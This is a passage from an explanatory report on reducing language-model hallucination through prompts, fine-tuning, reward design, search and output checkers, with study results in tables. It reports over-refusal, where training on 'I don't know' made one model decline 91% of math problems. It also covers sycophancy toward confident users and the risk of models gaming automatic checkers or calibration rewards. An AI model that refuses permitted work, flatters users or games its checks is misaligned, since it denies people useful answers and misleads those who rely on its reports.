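| Worse with a confident user | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 2, Mistral Large, Mistral Small 3.1, DeepSeek-V3-0324 | GPT-4o mini, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen 2.5 Max, DeepSeek-V3 |
| No significant effect of confidence | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 4 Maverick | Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B |

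A model near the statistical cut-off could easily have landed in a neighboring cell, so the two versions of DeepSeek-V3, for example, may not really differ. Other contrasts are much clearer. All three Claude models held up when users sounded confident but did worse when asked to be brief, while Qwen 2.5 Max showed the opposite pattern. So a model can resist one kind of bad prompt and not another.

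Dora thinks sycophancy could be a byproduct of training models to please people, and takes the resistance of the Claude and largest Llama models as a sign that developers can train it away. That would explain why the effect varies by company, but not why GPT-5 accepted invented medical details more often than GPT-4o yet improved far more with a warning. GPT-5 may follow its prompt more closely, which would make it more likely to accept a disease that the prompt presents as real, but also more likely to question it when the prompt advises doubt.

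This explanation is unproven. But if it is even partly right, a warning written for last year's model may be unnecessary for its successor, or have a much stronger effect than its author intended. The only way to find out is to test the same wording on the new model, with true details as well as false ones.

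## What fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change a model's weights and therefore what it does by default, while an instruction in the prompt affects one conversation. Further training can therefore improve or harm accuracy more than a prompt can. Depending on the examples and rewards, it can more than halve a model's wrong answers or make the model lose facts it used to recall.

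### New facts can damage old ones

If a model lacks a fact, the obvious fix is to train it on that fact. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model. They collected short questions about people, places and works, and asked the model each one 170 times with varied prompts. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer, which was the case for about 36% of the facts.

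They then fine-tuned copies of the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts. The copies learned the unknown facts much more slowly. Accuracy on separate test questions peaked when a copy had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones, and then it fell. With equal numbers of each, accuracy was 43.0% at the peak and 38.8% after 50 passes through the training data. A simple formula fitted the results well:

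- Test accuracy, in percent = 36.9 + 7.3*k* − 8.3*u*

Here *k* is the number of known facts the model has learned to answer, as a share of the whole training set, and *u* is the same share for unknown facts. Learning an unknown fact therefore did slightly more harm than learning a known one did good. The copy trained only on unknown facts did worst. Its accuracy on questions the original model had reliably answered correctly was 96% if training stopped early but 56% if it continued to the end.

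Stopping training early or removing the unknown facts from the training set avoids most of this harm, but the model then learns few or none of those facts.

### Interference between similar names

Gekhman and colleagues suspected that the training taught the model a habit of giving answers it had no basis for, because errors also rose on kinds of questions that the training set didn't include. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) compared this explanation with two others: that the model was running out of capacity, or that new facts were interfering with similar old ones.

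In one experiment, researchers invented places and taught a small model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which country each was in. Some names combined parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all the invented facts in both cases. Training on a million realistic names lowered its accuracy on real places by 39 percentage points, while training on the codes never lowered it by more than four. If the cause were a general habit of guessing or a lack of room to store facts, both kinds of name should have done similar damage.

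Kaplan and colleagues also tried names that were part realistic and part code. For each kind of name, the table shows the damage from 10,000 facts and how similar the model's internal representations of the names were to those of real cities before training. A similarity of 1 means the representations point in the same direction.

| Invented names | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on real places |
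|---|---|---|
| Random codes | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Realistic, with two tokens replaced by code | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Realistic, with one token replaced by code | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Their explanation treats the model as a memory that links each name to an answer. When training links Bergadena to Greece, it also raises the score of Greece for other names, in proportion to their similarity to Bergadena. If Greece overtakes Italy as the answer for Milan, the model has lost a fact. The explanation predicts the order of the rows but not the size of the losses. Realistic names were only 1.6 times as similar to real cities as the codes were, but caused losses about five times as large.

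The experiment covered only one kind of fact, so it doesn't rule out a more general effect. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier work in which newly learned answers became more likely even in unrelated contexts. Both effects may well occur when the training data are more varied.

Kaplan and colleagues tested two remedies. The first, self-distillation, lets the model learn new facts while keeping its other output stable:

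1. Train the model on known facts for one pass, so that it learns the question format.
2. Save a frozen copy of it.
3. Train it on known and new facts together, with a penalty for moving its output probabilities away from those of the frozen copy.

The second remedy is to freeze most of the weights and train only the attention layers, which move information between tokens. This suits a developer who wants to teach the model a task or a style without adding facts. The next table shows results after training on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. The last column gives accuracy on other facts that the model reliably knew before training.

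| Training | New facts learned | Other known facts still correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 95% | 78% |
| Self-distillation | Within 1.5 points of ordinary fine-tuning | 91% |
| Attention layers only | 1% | 93% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on known facts only | None | 96% |

Both remedies also worked on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of everyday requests and responses. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy on known facts from 82.0% to 79.5%, while self-distillation raised it to 85.2% and attention-only training to 86.0%. A judge model picked the self-distilled model's replies slightly more often than the ordinarily fine-tuned model's, and the attention-only model's replies slightly less often.

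These results are strong evidence that fine-tuning doesn't have to damage old facts. But the largest model Kaplan and colleagues tested had 8 billion weights, so the size of the benefit for a leading chatbot is unknown. Self-distillation also leaves a model just as likely to guess when it lacks a fact.

### Preferring text with fewer false claims

Developers can also train a model to favor its own more accurate writing. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) did this for short biographies and answers to medical questions. They had a model write several biographies of the same person, used software to split each into claims, and checked the claims against Wikipedia. They then compared the biographies in pairs and marked the one with the larger share of supported claims as preferred. Finally, they trained the model with direct preference optimization,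 which adjusts the weights to make the preferred text more likely and the rejected text less likely.

In a second version, the researchers scored claims using the model's own consistency instead of Wikipedia. If a biography described Yo-Yo Ma as a cellist, they asked a model 20 times which instrument he plays. The claim's score was the share of answers that matched the most common one.

The table shows the average number of claims per text for Llama 2 7B. The first row is for the model after ordinary fine-tuning on the same tasks.

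| Training | Biographies: correct | Biographies: wrong | Medical: correct | Medical: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 12.2 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| Preferences based on Wikipedia | 17.1 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 3.5 |
| Preferences based on consistency | 11.3 | 2.1 | 11.4 | 4.8 |

Training with Wikipedia cut errors by more than half in biographies and by almost half in medical answers, and the texts also contained more correct claims. Training with consistency worked nearly as well on biographies, though the model gave slightly fewer correct claims. But like the two-sample check, consistency can't detect a falsehood that the model repeats every time.

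A model trained against an automatic checker might learn to satisfy the checker without becoming more accurate. To test for this, Tian and colleagues had people check texts by Llama 1. After training, the share of correct claims rose from 58% to 85% in biographies and from 66% to 84% in medical answers, so most of the gain was a real improvement in accuracy. The benefit was smaller for Llama 2's chat version, which Meta had already trained on people's preferences. Errors per biography fell from 6.4 to 4.1, but errors per medical answer fell only from 5.5 to 5.3. The trained models also wrote in a plainer, less conversational style, and some users might prefer the more conversational one.

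### Teaching a model to say it is unsure

Ordinary fine-tuning pairs every question with an answer, so a model never sees an example of abstaining. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) added such examples. They had a model answer every training question, then added "I am sure" to the examples it had answered correctly and "I am unsure" to the rest, and fine-tuned it on the result.

On one set of questions with false premises, LLaMA 13B declined to answer 96% after this training, compared with 24% before any fine-tuning and 6% after ordinary fine-tuning. Every question in that set should be declined, so the result gives little evidence of how often the model declines questions it should answer.

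In one experiment, Gekhman and colleagues replaced the training answers for facts the model didn't know with "I don't know". The retrained model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. That is about 36 correct and 22 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 43 correct and 57 wrong after training on the real answers. The model therefore gave 35 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, but also seven fewer correct ones.

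The harm can be far greater on unfamiliar tasks. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on factual questions in a similar way, using "I don't know" as the answer to any question the model had missed in all 256 attempts. Before the training, the model solved 83% of a set of grade-school math problems. Afterward, it declined to answer 91% of them and solved 2%.

### A reward that separates errors from abstentions

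In reinforcement learning, the reward can reflect what the model is able to answer now, instead of what it knew before training. Wei and colleagues used this reward:

- Correct answer: +1
- Abstention: 0
- Wrong answer: −1

In a common reinforcement learning method, the model answers each question several times. Training then makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the average for that group of answers, and less likely if it is below. How much the rewards in the group vary affects the size of the adjustment but not its direction.

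Suppose the model answers a question four times and abstains once. The table shows the abstention's reward minus the group's average under two rules. The accuracy-only rule gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else.

| The other three answers | Accuracy-only reward | Three-outcome reward |
|---|---|---|
| All wrong | 0 | +0.75 |
| One correct, two wrong | −0.5 | +0.25 |
| Two correct, one wrong | −1 | −0.25 |
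| All correct | −1.5 | −0.75 |

For the second row, the three-outcome rewards are 1, −1, −1 and 0, which average −0.25. The abstention's reward of 0 is 0.25 above the average, so training makes abstaining more likely.

The accuracy-only reward never encourages abstention. When all the other answers are wrong, they receive the same reward as the abstention, so the model learns nothing from the question. The three-outcome reward encourages abstention when wrong answers outnumber correct ones and discourages it otherwise, which is equivalent to the 50% confidence threshold that the net score implies.

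Wei and colleagues trained models on one set of factual questions and tested them on four sets. The next table gives average results for Llama 3.1 8B without search.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 32% | 53% | 15% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 25% | 75% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning with "I don't know" labels | 20% | 34% | 47% |
| Accuracy-only reward | 37% | 63% | 0% |
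| Three-outcome reward | 31% | 21% | 49% |

The three-outcome reward cut the released model's wrong answers by more than half and lowered its accuracy by only one percentage point. Accuracy was six points lower than with the accuracy-only reward. Qwen 2.5 7B lost more accuracy, as its correct answers fell from 23% to 19% while its wrong answers fell from 61% to 13%.

The reward also caused few needless refusals on the grade-school math problems. Llama declined 2.7% of them and solved 84.6%, slightly more than before the training. Wei and colleagues did not count how many of the declined factual questions each model could have answered, so the change in accuracy is the best available indication of how often the models declined those questions needlessly.

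Developers can make a model more or less cautious by changing the reward for abstaining. When given search results, Llama trained with a reward of −0.5 abstained on 15% of one set of questions and answered 27% wrongly. Raising the reward to +0.5 increased abstentions to 34% and reduced wrong answers to 16%, but correct answers also fell from about 58% to 50%.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

A model can also learn to answer every question and report how likely the answer is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to state a confidence *q* between 0 and 1 with each answer. Let *c* be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is:

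- Reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of the accuracy of probability forecasts. Suppose a model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right. If the model states 90% confidence, it earns 0.99 when right and −0.81 when wrong, or −0.27 on average. If it states 30%, it earns 0.51 when right and −0.09 when wrong, or 0.09 on average. No other stated confidence gives a higher average.

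Under Damani and colleagues' rule, a model that states its true chance of being right, *p*, earns *p*² on average, so it does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. A model could maximize a reward for calibration alone by giving a deliberately false answer with 0% confidence. Their rule would give that answer zero, less than the average reward for an honest guess with any chance of being right.

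Researchers trained two versions of Qwen 2.5 7B on questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which were missing. One version was rewarded only for correct answers, and the other was also rewarded for confidence that matched its accuracy. The two were about equally accurate, at 63.0% and 62.1%, but the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 37 percentage points for the first and 3 for the second. On six other sets of questions, the second version was slightly more accurate than the first, and its gap was 21 points, compared with 46 for the first and 40 for the model before training.

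A gap of 21 points is still large, and Damani and colleagues found that the model sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers. The reward also doesn't train the model to abstain, since even a guess with a 1% chance of being right earns slightly more than zero on average. An application would have to hide low-confidence answers or show the confidence to the user.

### When only correct answers earn a reward

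Reasoning models are typically trained on math and programming problems whose answers a program can check. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both receive zero reward, the training does not favor abstaining over guessing. To measure the effect, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models with up to 8 billion weights on about 40,000 competition problems and then gave them problems with no answer.

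In one such problem, someone writes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard and erases one. The remaining numbers average 35 7/17, and the model has to find the erased number. In the original problem, the numbers start at 1, but the altered version leaves this out, so many answers are possible. A model trained in the usual way assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

All four models refused less often after the training. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, for example, went from declining 30% of one set of unanswerable math problems to declining 8%, although every prompt invited it to reply "I don't know."

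Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded the model for declining to answer them. The table shows the results for the same Qwen model.

| Test | Usual training | With 10% unanswerable problems |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable math problems declined | 8% | 85% |
| Unanswerable factual questions declined | 9% | 99% |
| Grade-school math problems solved | 90% | 85% |
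| Competition problems solved (AMC 2023) | 57% | 50% |

The training included only math, so the result on factual questions is encouraging. But Shi and colleagues didn't test how often the model declined factual questions that do have answers. Some needless refusals seem likely, because o3-mini altered the training problems to make them unanswerable, and about 13% of a checked sample of its alterations had failed. Training may therefore have rewarded the model for refusing a few solvable problems. The best proportion of unanswerable problems in the training data also varied. The smallest model hardly changed with 10% but declined most unanswerable questions with 30%. With 50%, Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy on solvable problems fell from 36% to 25%.

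OpenAI's reasoning models of April 2025 showed a similar pattern. OpenAI's system card gives hallucination rates on PersonQA, a test about public figures, of 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini, compared with 16% for the older o1. o3 was also more accurate than o1, at 59% compared with 47%. If these are shares of all questions, o1 left about 37% unanswered and o3 about 8%, so o3 could recall more of the facts but also guessed much more often. Training that rewarded only correct answers may have caused this, but the models also differed in other ways. For example, o4-mini is smaller and was less accurate than o1, so it probably lacked more of the facts.

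### From one released model to the next

By late 2026, some developers had greatly reduced guessing in the models they sell, most clearly OpenAI in its Terra line. The first two rows of this table give the line's scores on AA-Omniscience, and the other rows are derived from them.

| | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-6.1 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 42.3% | 47.6% |
| Hallucination rate (wrong, out of questions not answered correctly) | 89.4% | 34.5% |
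| Wrong, out of all questions | 52% | 18% |
| Partially correct or not attempted | 6% | 34% |
| Net score | −9 | 30 |

Better recall explains only a small part of the drop in wrong answers, from 52% of all questions for GPT-6.1 Terra's predecessor to 18% for GPT-6.1 Terra. If the hallucination rate had stayed the same, the newer model's higher accuracy would have lowered wrong answers only to 47%. The rest of the drop came from the model guessing less often.

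GPT-6.1 Terra may still decline some questions it could answer correctly, and its broader knowledge could hide the loss. The loss is probably small. If only about one in ten of the missing answers would have been right, roughly as with GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, it loses about three correct answers per 100 questions.

Google's models seem to have changed even more. When Gemini 3 Pro failed to give a correct answer in Kalai and colleagues' SimpleQA test, it gave a wrong one about 97% of the time. The equivalent rate for Gemini 4 Argon on AA-Omniscience is 4%. The tests use different questions and instructions, but these differences are unlikely to explain most of such a large gap.

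Neither OpenAI nor Google appears to have published an experiment showing what made the difference. OpenAI's researchers have argued for tests that penalize errors, and its public rules for its models rank admitting ignorance above giving a wrong answer. These describe the company's goals but not the examples or rewards it used to train GPT-6.1 Terra.

The scores also can't show which method was used on Terra. Wei and colleagues' reward cut Llama's wrong answers from 53% to 21% with little change in accuracy, which is close to Terra's change. But Kalai and colleagues' consistency check had a similar effect on GPT-5 without training, and a model might also learn to make such a check while it reasons. Training on "I don't know" labels can have a similar effect too. It makes the model lose some correct answers, but the scores could hide that loss if the new model also knows more.

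More reasoning alone is a less likely explanation. Artificial Analysis lists Claude Fable 5.2 at three reasoning settings, and the model answered 12% or 13% of all questions wrong at each one. However, this evidence comes from a different company's model, and all three settings involve a lot of reasoning.

Whatever Google changed, Gemini 4 Argon still makes other kinds of errors, such as adding unsupported claims to summaries. Rewarding a model for abstaining on short questions might not affect these errors much, because a model writing a summary rarely faces a clear choice between answering and declining. It would have to leave out an unsupported detail and keep the rest.

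## What search and supplied documents change

Developers can train a model to indicate that it lacks a fact, but supplying the missing fact takes a search engine or a document. When the right text is in the prompt, the gain can be very large. Hu and colleagues removed nearly all the errors on their scientist questions by supplying both scientists' profiles. But the researchers chose those profiles, which contained the answer. A chatbot that searches the web has to find the right page itself and usually has to cite it too.

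### From the question to the citation

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the sources that models cite support what they write. In an example on its website, a chatbot writes that SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of short factual questions, covers "time-sensitive knowledge" and cites OpenAI's paper on the test. The paper is real and correctly cited, but it requires answers that don't change over time.

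A system that searches the web could make this mistake, or a related one, at any of five steps:

| Step | What happens | What could go wrong with the SimpleQA question |
|---|---|---|
| Query | The model decides to search and writes the search terms | It answers from memory, or its terms bring up pages about other tests |
| Selection | Software ranks the results, and the model opens some of them | It opens a blog post that describes the test wrongly and skips the paper |
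| Reading | The model receives all or part of the page | It gets only the abstract, which leaves out the rule about answers |
| Answer | The model writes its reply | It has the rule in its prompt but writes the opposite |
| Citation | The model attaches a source to the claim | It cites a different paper, or gives the wrong year |

The remedy depends on what went wrong. If a page is false, a model can report it accurately and still mislead the user. If the search finds nothing, the model has to decline to answer or rely on its training, and it may invent a reference. If the model misreads an accurate page, a better search engine won't help. A citation can also fail to support a true claim, perhaps because the model drew the claim from its training and then added a plausible reference.

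HalluHard counts a claim as a hallucination if it cites the wrong reference or one that doesn't support it. It therefore counts true claims with the wrong citation as hallucinations and doesn't catch false claims copied accurately from an incorrect page.

### How HalluHard works

The test has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, medical guidelines and research, and 200 on programming. A second model plays the user and writes two follow-up questions based on the conversation so far, for three turns in total. For the first three subjects, the tested model must cite its sources in the text.

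To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues used 100 of the opening questions in each of those three subjects and checked five randomly chosen claims per reply, or up to 1,500 claims per model and subject. Their judge, a version of GPT-5 mini, searches for the cited source and opens the full text, including PDFs. It first checks whether the source exists and matches the citation, then whether the source supports the claim.

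For programming, the judge reads the whole reply and flags it if any installation step, import or function call is made up. The programming rate is therefore a share of replies, whereas the other rates are shares of claims.

Under its instructions for legal cases, the judge must mark a whole reference wrong if the year or page number is wrong, just as it would for an invented case. It must also treat a claim as unsupported if the source supports only part of it. A lawyer would care about a wrong page number, but most readers would find it far less serious than a fictional case. The rates therefore probably overstate how often the answers would seriously mislead someone.

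### Results with and without search

Fan and colleagues tested two models both ways. The table gives hallucination rates in percent.

| Subject | GPT-5.2 Thinking | The same, with search | Claude Opus 4.5 | The same, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5 | 35.6 | 44.8 | 33.0 |
| Research | 75.3 | 52.6 | 84.0 | 29.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0 | 48.8 | 85.6 | 29.2 |
| Programming | 32.2 | 15.8 | 25.7 | 29.0 |
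| Average | 53.8 | 38.2 | 60.0 | 30.2 |

Search lowered both averages considerably. It lowered GPT-5.2 Thinking's average by more than the upgrade from GPT-5 Thinking did. Without search, GPT-5 Thinking averaged 64.8%, 11 points higher than GPT-5.2 Thinking. Opus had a higher average than GPT-5.2 Thinking without search but a lower one with it.

The rate rose with search in two of the eight comparisons, by 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 Thinking on legal cases and by 3.3 points for Opus on programming. With about 1,500 claims or 600 replies in each setting, differences of that size could easily be chance. About two-thirds of the rise for Opus came from questions on Elixir, one of the four programming languages tested, and its rate on R didn't change. The results give little reason to think that search makes models less accurate, and they are good evidence that it helps with research and medical questions.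 However, they cover only two models from late 2025, so they can't establish how search affects newer ones such as Claude Fable 5.

Gemini's results with search are missing because Fan and colleagues' judge couldn't open the links that Google's search service returned, and so couldn't check the citations.

### Real references that don't support the claim

For research questions, Fan and colleagues also reported how often the reference itself was wrong. Subtracting that figure from the overall rate gives the share of claims whose reference was sound but didn't support them.

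| Share of claims | GPT-5.2 Thinking | The same, with search | Claude Opus 4.5 | The same, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference wrong or nonexistent | 28% | 6% | 39% | 7% |
| Reference sound, claim unsupported | 47% | 46% | 45% | 23% |
| Neither problem | 25% | 47% | 16% | 70% |

Search removed most of the bad references for both models, but nearly half of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims still cited a real paper that didn't support them. Among claims with sound references, the unsupported share fell from about two-thirds to half for GPT-5.2 Thinking and from about three-quarters to a quarter for Opus.

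The remaining errors are harder for a user to catch. Looking up an invented paper soon shows that it doesn't exist, but a misdescribed paper is cited with the right title and authors, so the user has to read it to find the mistake.

Fan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the models being unable to open PDFs from the links they found, since many research papers are available mainly in that format. A model may have seen only a title, an abstract or a few lines in the search results, yet it still writes about the paper's methods or findings. Developers could fix this fault in the reading step without changing the model's weights.

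Claude also cited encyclopedic pages far more often, while GPT more often found research papers. Fan and colleagues think this difference probably explains much of the gap between the two models. If so, part of Claude's advantage comes from citing pages that are easier to read. That would probably suit a student who wants a reliable overview, but a researcher who needs the original study might prefer GPT's sources, provided the model could read them.

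### Errors that carry into later turns

In the three subjects that require citations, hallucination rates rose as the conversation went on. A model receives the whole conversation before each reply, including its own mistakes, and Fan and colleagues argue that it builds on them. They counted how many of the incorrect references in the first reply to a research question appeared again later:

| Model, without search | Incorrect references in the first turn | Repeated later |
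|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 166 | 34 (20%) |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 152 | 19 (13%) |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 223 | 21 (9%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 256 | 10 (4%) |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 433 | 16 (4%) |

Errors do carry over, but at least 80% of the incorrect references were not repeated, so repetition is unlikely to be the only reason the rates rose. An invented case could also lead a model to make new claims about the same case, which this count might miss. The questions may also have become harder. The model playing the user had instructions to ask specific follow-up questions about precedents or principles, and a narrow legal question is more likely to concern an obscure case.

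In programming, the rate fell from turn to turn. These conversations tended to start with a broad request to build something and then narrow to fixing one function, which left the model less room to make things up. Narrower questions therefore seem to help when the material is already in the conversation, but may hurt when the model has to find more.

The count of repeated references covers only models without search. Search might keep a model from repeating an error, because a model that looks up its earlier reference could find that it doesn't exist. Search could also lead to more errors if the model bases its next query on a false claim. A user who finds a mistake can avoid the problem by starting a new conversation, since the old error is then no longer in the prompt.

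### What broadcasters found in news answers

HalluHard's questions are deliberately hard. A large study of news answers gives a better idea of how chatbots do on questions that ordinary people ask, although it didn't compare answers with and without search. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran the study with the BBC and reported it in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Working in 14 languages, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists from the broadcasters took part.

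According to a press release from EBU (2025), 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. The most common kind was missing, misleading or incorrect attribution, found in 31% of answers, while 20% had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information. Some answers had both. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported that 81% of answers had a problem when minor ones were included.

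Gemini accounts for much of the total number of problems. EBU found significant problems in 76% of its answers. It found significant sourcing problems in 72%, compared with less than 25% for each of the other three assistants, so the overall sourcing rate of 31% isn't typical of any of the four. If all four answered equal numbers of questions, the other three averaged about 35% for significant problems and 17% for sourcing problems.

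The 20% figure is closest to a rate of factual error, but it combines different failures. An outdated answer may come from a search that returned an old page, while an invented detail may come from the model itself. Some answers presented satire or opinion as fact, perhaps because the model repeated a real page accurately but did not identify what kind of page it was.

The broadcasters also had a stake in the result, because chatbots compete with them for readers and may damage their reputations by misquoting them. That could have made the journalists stricter, but it is a poor explanation for the gap between Gemini and the other assistants, since the same broadcasters assessed all four.

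Assistants improved somewhat during 2025. In a BBC study published in February, 51% of answers to questions about BBC news had significant problems. ASIS International gives a figure of 37% for the later study, presumably for the BBC's part alone, since the rate for the whole study was 45%. The German international broadcaster DW reported in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* that the EBU and its members wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis. They do not appear to have published a 2026 edition, so the 45% figure comes from assistants that companies have since replaced.

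### Why a model can't look up every statement

A long answer may contain dozens of claims, and looking them all up would still leave errors. Suppose an answer has 40 claims, each with an independent 5% chance of being wrong. The chance that the answer contains at least one error is 87%. If the model looks up every claim and corrects four out of five errors, that chance falls to 33%.

Searches are cheap, at about 11 cents per ten replies for HalluHard's judge, or roughly a fifth of a cent per claim checked. But a model also has to open the pages and compare them with what it wrote, which adds to the cost and makes the user wait.

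When models reason more, they can cite more references, which leaves more to check. On legal questions without search, Opus cited 734 different references at low reasoning effort and 1,073 at high effort, while its hallucination rate stayed at about 45%. GPT-5.2 also cited more, going from 647 references with no reasoning to 920 at high effort, but its hallucination rate fell from 46.4% to 25.7%.

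Some statements can't be checked without their context. Fan and colleagues had the judge read whole programming replies because a reply may define its own functions, and a web search for one of those would find nothing. In ordinary prose, "He resigned a year later" can't be checked without knowing who resigned and from what. Checking is also harder when a conclusion draws on many sources. The statement that most trials of a drug found no benefit may not appear on any single page, and the model would then have to find and read the trials.

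A model therefore has to choose what to look up, which requires some sense of what it doesn't know. In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues asked models short questions about works by lesser-known artists and papers with fewer than 50 citations, then asked similar questions about invented artworks and papers. The models were more likely to abstain on the invented items and tended to give wrong answers about the obscure real ones. The researchers suggest that obscure real items leave some traces in the training data, enough to prompt a guess. Claude 3.5 Haiku's wrong answer about Andrej Karpathy's papers fits this explanation, since the model recognized his name.

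The experiment didn't test when models search. But if partial familiarity also makes a model less likely to search, it will often skip the search when one matters most. A developer could require a search for every reference and figure, even when the model appears to have the answer, but replies would be slower.

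## What output checks and product guardrails change

A company can run a separate check on the finished reply before the user sees it, without relying on the model to decide what to look up. The model still makes the same errors, but fewer reach the user. The check also removes some correct statements.

### From a draft to a warning

A typical check has four steps:

1. Split the reply into claims that can each be true or false on their own.
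2. Find evidence for or against each claim.
3. Score how well the evidence supports the claim.
4. If the score is too low, block the reply, rewrite the claim or warn the user.

Monperrus (2026), in *MonperrusBench*, asked 29 models for a biography of himself, a software researcher who isn't widely known. GPT-4 gave his birth year as 1978, and Gemini 3 Pro dated his doctorate to 2007. Suppose a chatbot combined these errors and wrote, "Monperrus, born in 1978, received his doctorate from the University of Rennes 1 in 2007." A check might go like this:

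| Claim | What a search might find | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| He was born in 1978 | Nothing | No evidence |
| His doctorate is from Rennes 1 | A thesis catalog that lists Rennes 1 | Supported |
| He received it in 2007 | The same entry, dated 2008 | Contradicted |

The wrong year is easy to fix because the catalog gives the right one. The stated birth year is also wrong, since he was born in 1981, but it is harder to fix because the search found no evidence for or against it. Deleting every claim that lacks evidence would remove this error but also many true details about little-known people, while keeping such claims would leave the error in.

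Blocking a flagged reply leaves the user with nothing, rewriting it can introduce a new error, and a warning works only if the user acts on it. Chatbots tend to display a reply as they write it, so a check on the finished text must either delay the reply or withdraw words that the user has already read.

### Why many warnings are wrong

Even a good checker gives many false alarms when most claims are true. Suppose a chatbot makes 1,000 claims, of which 50 are false, and the checker catches 80% of the false claims but wrongly flags 5% of the true ones. It flags 40 false claims and about 48 of the 950 true ones, so more than half of its flags are false alarms. It also misses 10 false claims.

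The check is still useful, because only about 1.1% of the claims that pass are false, compared with 5% of all claims before the check. But a claim flagged with a warning is more likely to be true than false. The next table shows results for the same checker on models that make more or fewer errors.

| False claims per 1,000 | False claims flagged | True claims flagged | Share of flagged claims that are false | False claims that pass |
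|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 160 | 40 | 80% | 40 |
| 50 | 40 | 48 | 46% | 10 |
| 10 | 8 | 50 | 14% | 2 |

A better model makes the same checker's warnings less trustworthy. If a company upgrades its model but keeps its old checker, users could start to ignore the warnings altogether.

False alarms matter even more if the company blocks whole replies. If a reply contains 20 true claims and the checker has an independent 5% chance of wrongly flagging each one, it has a 64% chance of flagging at least one. For long replies, acting on individual claims is usually better than blocking the whole reply.

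Most checkers produce a score, and the company chooses the threshold at which to act. The table shows three thresholds for the example with 50 false claims. The middle row is the checker above, and the other two are invented but plausible.

| Threshold | False claims caught | True claims wrongly flagged | False claims that pass | True claims lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 96% | 20% | 2 | 190 |
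| Middle | 80% | 5% | 10 | 48 |
| Lenient | 50% | 1% | 25 | 10 |

Moving from the middle setting to the strict one stops eight more false claims but loses about 142 more true ones. That is worthwhile only if a false claim does at least roughly 18 times as much harm as losing a true one, which might be the case for drug doses but probably not for film trivia. Moving from the lenient setting to the middle one is worthwhile if a false claim does at least about two and a half times as much harm.

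### Comparing the reply with documents

The most direct check compares each claim with a document that the model received or that the checker found. The graders used for summaries work this way, and they made many mistakes on FaithBench's difficult passages.

A document check also inherits any errors in the documents. *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026) reports an example from the organization's monitoring of chatbots' answers about the US midterm elections. On October 20, a firm called Wedgewood Polls admitted that it had been fabricating survey data. By then, the invented numbers had appeared in chatbots' answers about 15 races.

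A checker would probably have approved those answers, since the polls existed and the chatbots could have reported them accurately. Asking for a second source wouldn't have helped much, because several major poll aggregators, including *The New York Times*, had picked up the firm's numbers.

### Measuring disagreement between answers

When no document is available, a checker can ask the model the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) developed a precise measure of this agreement in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. When they asked one model what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, using identical instructions each time, it sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, KRAS G12D. They call such arbitrary errors confabulations.

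Comparing the wording isn't enough, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. Farquhar and colleagues therefore group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a second model judges. The simplest version of their measure, as *HalluScan* (2026) writes it out, needs only the answers and not the model's internal probabilities. If the model gives *K* answers and group *k* contains *n*ₖ of them, then:

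- Share of answers in group *k*: *p*ₖ = *n*ₖ / *K*
- Semantic entropy: *H* = −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ

The sum runs over all the groups. Dividing *H* by ln *K*, its highest possible value, gives a score between 0 and 1. With ten answers:

| How the ten answers divide by meaning | Semantic entropy | Score from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
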